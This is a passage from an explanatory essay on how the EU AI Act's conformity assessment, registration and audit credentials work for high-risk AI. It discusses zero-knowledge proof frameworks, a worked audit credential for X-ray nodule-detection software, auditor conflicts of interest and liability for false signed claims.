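Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, a step called conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* page explains that the provider assesses its own system for every use in Annex III except biometrics. A bank that built a credit-scoring model could sign a credential for the result, but the credential would only attest to the bank's assessment of its own model.

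Medical devices go through their existing assessment procedure, which for diagnostic software usually involves a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a government. The assessor checks compliance with the AI Act at the same time. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, the assessor gets full access to the training, validation and test data where relevant. It can also demand more evidence and run its own tests. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only when all other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

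A zero-knowledge proof could matter most for that last condition. The developer could commit to the weights, prove their error rate on fresh X-rays chosen by the assessor, and argue that the assessor no longer needs the weights. The assessor might reasonably disagree, since someone with the weights can look for faults that no test was designed to find. A proof is less useful for the training data, because the assessor can open the files and see whether an image labelled "healthy adult" shows a child.

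A certificate under Annex VII must give the assessor's conclusions, any conditions for its validity, and the data needed to identify the system. It lasts at most five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. A digest would identify the system exactly, but the Act doesn't require one.

The law requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, and a digest can't show whether a modification is substantial. If the developer corrects one weight, the digest changes but the certificate may remain valid. Lowering the score at which the software reports a nodule changes the software's behavior without changing the digest of the weights. Some systems also keep learning after sale, and the resulting changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned and documented them in advance. The assessor could sign a short supplement that links each approved digest to the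 previous one, but a person would still have to decide which changes matter.

Providers of most Annex III systems must also register them in an EU database before sale, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 49 Registration*. A provider that has concluded that its Annex III system is not high-risk must register it too. The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* site is open to the public, apart from some security-related entries, but is still labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept". The hospital wouldn't find its X-ray software there, because the registration duty doesn't cover Annex I products.

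A signed entry would show who registered a system and when, but not whether the provider classified it correctly, which depends on what the system does in practice. The European Parliament and Council made the classification harder for outsiders to judge by removing the summary of the provider's reasons from the public entries for systems declared not high-risk. Providers must still document their reasons, and authorities can request the document. If the public entry included a digest of the document, an authority could confirm that the provider had not written it after a complaint arrived.

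### ZKMLOps, a framework for proofs of compliance

ZKMLOps is an attempt to make zero-knowledge proofs part of ordinary compliance work. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built a service that runs existing proof tools in a fixed order. First, a software architect and a machine-learning engineer record the audit's purpose, the part of the system it concerns and the tool they chose. The service then takes the audit through setup, key exchange, proof and verification, checking at each step that the necessary files are in place. Developers can add a new tool without rewriting the rest.

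In a hypothetical example from Scaramuzza and colleagues, a bank has to convince an auditing company that its credit scores come from the approved model. The bank sends a verification key and a proof but keeps the model secret. The researchers leave trials in real companies to future work.

They measured how long several tools took to prove that a network had computed its answer correctly, averaging ten runs on a server with eight processor cores.

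| Network | SNARK tool (Circom) | ezkl | Other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network | 0.75 s | 0.49 s | 315 s (STARK) |
| Small image network | 0.80 s | 1.39 s | 2,608 s (STARK) |
| Handwritten-digit network | 4.2 s | 18.3 s | Not tested |
| LeNet-5 | 18.8 s | 65.7 s | 0.33 s (GKR) |

Checking a proof took less than a second in every case, and the proofs ranged from 0.8 kilobytes with Circom to 767 kilobytes with ezkl. The approach works for small models, though proof size depends heavily on the tool. But the largest model tested, LeNet-5, is a 1990s design with about 60,000 weights. The tests also covered only a model's answers, so they don't show whether a bank could prove how it trained its model or that its data were fair.

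Scaramuzza and colleagues say they chose ezkl for the bank partly because it needs no secret setup and resists quantum computers. Both claims appear to be wrong, because ezkl by default relies on the same kind of elliptic-curve parameters as ZkAudit. Those parameters were generated from a secret number and would not withstand an attack by a quantum computer.

The example also doesn't securely bind the proof to the model the auditor approved. The proof shows that a score came from the model that matches the verification key, but the bank supplies that key. Unless the auditor recorded the key when it approved the model, the bank could generate a key for a different model and every check would succeed.

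If the proof is valid, the service returns "compliant", and the auditor can issue a compliance certificate. The auditor has learned only that the declared model produced the score. The model might still be inaccurate or biased, and the Act has requirements on accuracy and bias.

### ZKAP, a proposal without a prototype

The attorney Radoslav Radoslavov goes further in a post on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site. He proposes *ZKAP*, which is not Commission policy. Each time a system produced an answer, it would prove that it had met selected legal duties. Regulators would receive proofs of less than 2 megabytes and check them in milliseconds, without seeing the model or anyone's data.

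Radoslavov acknowledges that he has no working prototype and that no independent experts have reviewed the design. He estimates that existing open-source libraries cover about 70% of the cryptography and that the rest would take seven months. He has also filed patent applications, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. Two of the deadlines he gives do not match the law. He dates the Act's bans on certain practices to August 2026, although most have applied since February 2025, and he dates the Annex III rules to August 2027, although they apply from December 2027.

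His plan is to turn measurable duties into equations and leave concepts such as proportionality to people. The rule on logs suggests that the equations might cover little. A program can easily check that a provider kept its logs for six months. But the same sentence of the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", which could be many years for a cancer-screening tool, so a provider could pass the six-month check and still break the law.

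### An audit credential written out

A better use of credentials is to state exactly what an auditor did. Suppose the developer hires an auditor to test the part of the X-ray software that looks for lung nodules. The credential might read as follows.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Auditor | did:web:auditor.example |
| Model | Nodule detector, version 4.2 |
| Digest of the weights (SHA-384) | 5b90 e21c … 77fa |
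| Other files covered | Digests of the image-preparation code and the settings |
| Scope | Adults, standing X-rays, four named types of scanner, a radiologist reads every image |
| Tests | 4,800 X-rays taken at three hospitals from April to June 2026, sent to the developer only after it had committed to the model |
| Result | 288 wrong (6.0%); true error rate between 4% and 8%, with 95% confidence |
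| Not tested | Children, portable scanners, patients' consent, effect on treatment |
| Earlier attempts | One failed audit, version 4.1, February 2026 |
| Paid by | The developer, a fixed fee agreed in advance |
| Legal status | Voluntary audit, not a certificate under the AI Act |
| Issued and expires | 1 October 2026; 30 September 2027 |
| Void if | Any listed file changes, a hospital uses the model outside the scope, or monitoring finds more than 8% errors |
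| Status | Revocation list 1, position 20,518 |
| Signature | Made with the auditor's key no. 2 |

The hospital could check the signature, the revocation list, and whether the auditor is on a list it trusts. If it runs the model itself, it could also compare the digests. The other conditions depend on people, because the digest doesn't show that a ward has started using a portable scanner, and the auditor can't revoke the credential for a problem that nobody reports.

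If the hospital's software reduces all this to a green tick and the words "Audited, valid until 30 September 2027", a buyer could easily conclude that the model is safe, lawful and good at finding nodules. The audit doesn't even establish that the model is good at finding nodules. If 240 of the 4,800 X-rays showed a nodule, a program that always answered "no nodule" would be wrong on only 5% of them, a lower error rate than the audited model's. The credential would look the same even if the audited model had missed 200 of the 240 nodules and raised 88 false alarms.

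The auditor should therefore report missed nodules and false alarms separately. The page should show the scope and the untested conditions next to the tick, because few buyers will open the full record. Even then, a salesperson can leave out the table and say only "independently certified".

### Why developers disclose little

Developers may not want to publish such a table, since they often prefer to disclose less. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores large AI companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 to 40 between the 2024 and 2025 editions, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the researchers changed some of the questions and companies. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

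Zero-knowledge proofs help a company that only wants to keep its data from competitors, but not one that expects the proved fact itself to lead to a lawsuit. For example, a developer that suspects its training data contain pirated books would not want to prove how many. Signatures may even discourage disclosure, because a lawyer who knows that a signed claim will last for years may advise the company to make it vaguer or leave it out. Voluntary credentials will therefore probably come mostly from companies with favorable facts to report, and legal duties are needed to get disclosure from the rest.

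### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

Under Article 43, a provider that needs a notified body to assess a biometric system can normally choose which one, so notified bodies have the same reason to be lenient as the assessors that Gaia-X providers pay. Annex VII limits shopping around somewhat by requiring the provider to declare in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body.

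The Omnibus sets out a different arrangement for AI systems that the AI Office supervises. When one of these systems needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body and can withdraw the assignment immediately if the body does it badly. The body acts for the Commission, but the provider still pays it directly.

Evidence from another field suggests that this could help. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Naming the payer in a credential is a much weaker measure because it discloses the conflict of interest to the hospital without removing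 it.

### Small firms and affected people

The cost of test data is hardest on small firms, because a firm with ten employees needs as many expert-labelled X-rays as a multinational. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for technical documentation, which assessors must accept, but it doesn't make the X-rays cheaper. Several small firms could share the cost of a test set, provided that none of them saw it before committing to a model.

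A credential is least useful to the people a model affects, and if anything makes decisions about them look harder to challenge. A bank might reject a loan applicant and add that an auditor has certified its model. The applicant can't tell from an overall error rate whether this rejection was an error, and probably has no software to read the credential.

The Act has better remedies for this. People can complain to an authority, and those affected by an important decision based on an Annex III system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Equality bodies and similar authorities can obtain documentation in accessible language from the market regulator. The right to an explanation does not cover Annex I products, so a patient whose nodule the X-ray software missed would have to rely on medical law. A credential could support a complaint if the bank gave the borrower a signed record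 of the decision, with the model's version and an address for appeals, and if someone at that address could reverse the decision.

### A false signed claim as evidence

Despite these limits, the main argument for credentials is that a false signed statement leaves evidence, as with the collector's consent claim. A developer that signs "No images of children" in 2027 can't deny making that claim if an inspector finds 900 such images in 2029.

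Liability for a false credential is less clear. The AI Act sets fines for giving authorities or notified bodies misleading information in reply to a request. A developer that shows a hospital a false credential isn't replying to such a request, so the hospital would probably have to rely on its contract or on general rules against misleading business claims. An authority could close this gap by asking the developer to confirm its published credentials, because a false reply would expose the developer to a fine.

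Several parties may also have signed credentials. The collector vouched for the images, the developer for the training and the auditor for the test, and each can argue that it relied on the one before. Separate credentials show which party made the false claim, but an investigator would need e-mails, records and witnesses to determine whether that party lied, was careless or made an honest mistake.

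The evidence also has to last until someone investigates. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to use its powers, but a provider may be allowed to delete its logs after six months. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model, and the tool rejects an applicant in January 2028. If the applicant complains in 2029, the AI Office can order the company to keep its records, but the log of that decision may already have been deleted. If the applicant had received a signed record of the decision at the time, that record would still exist.
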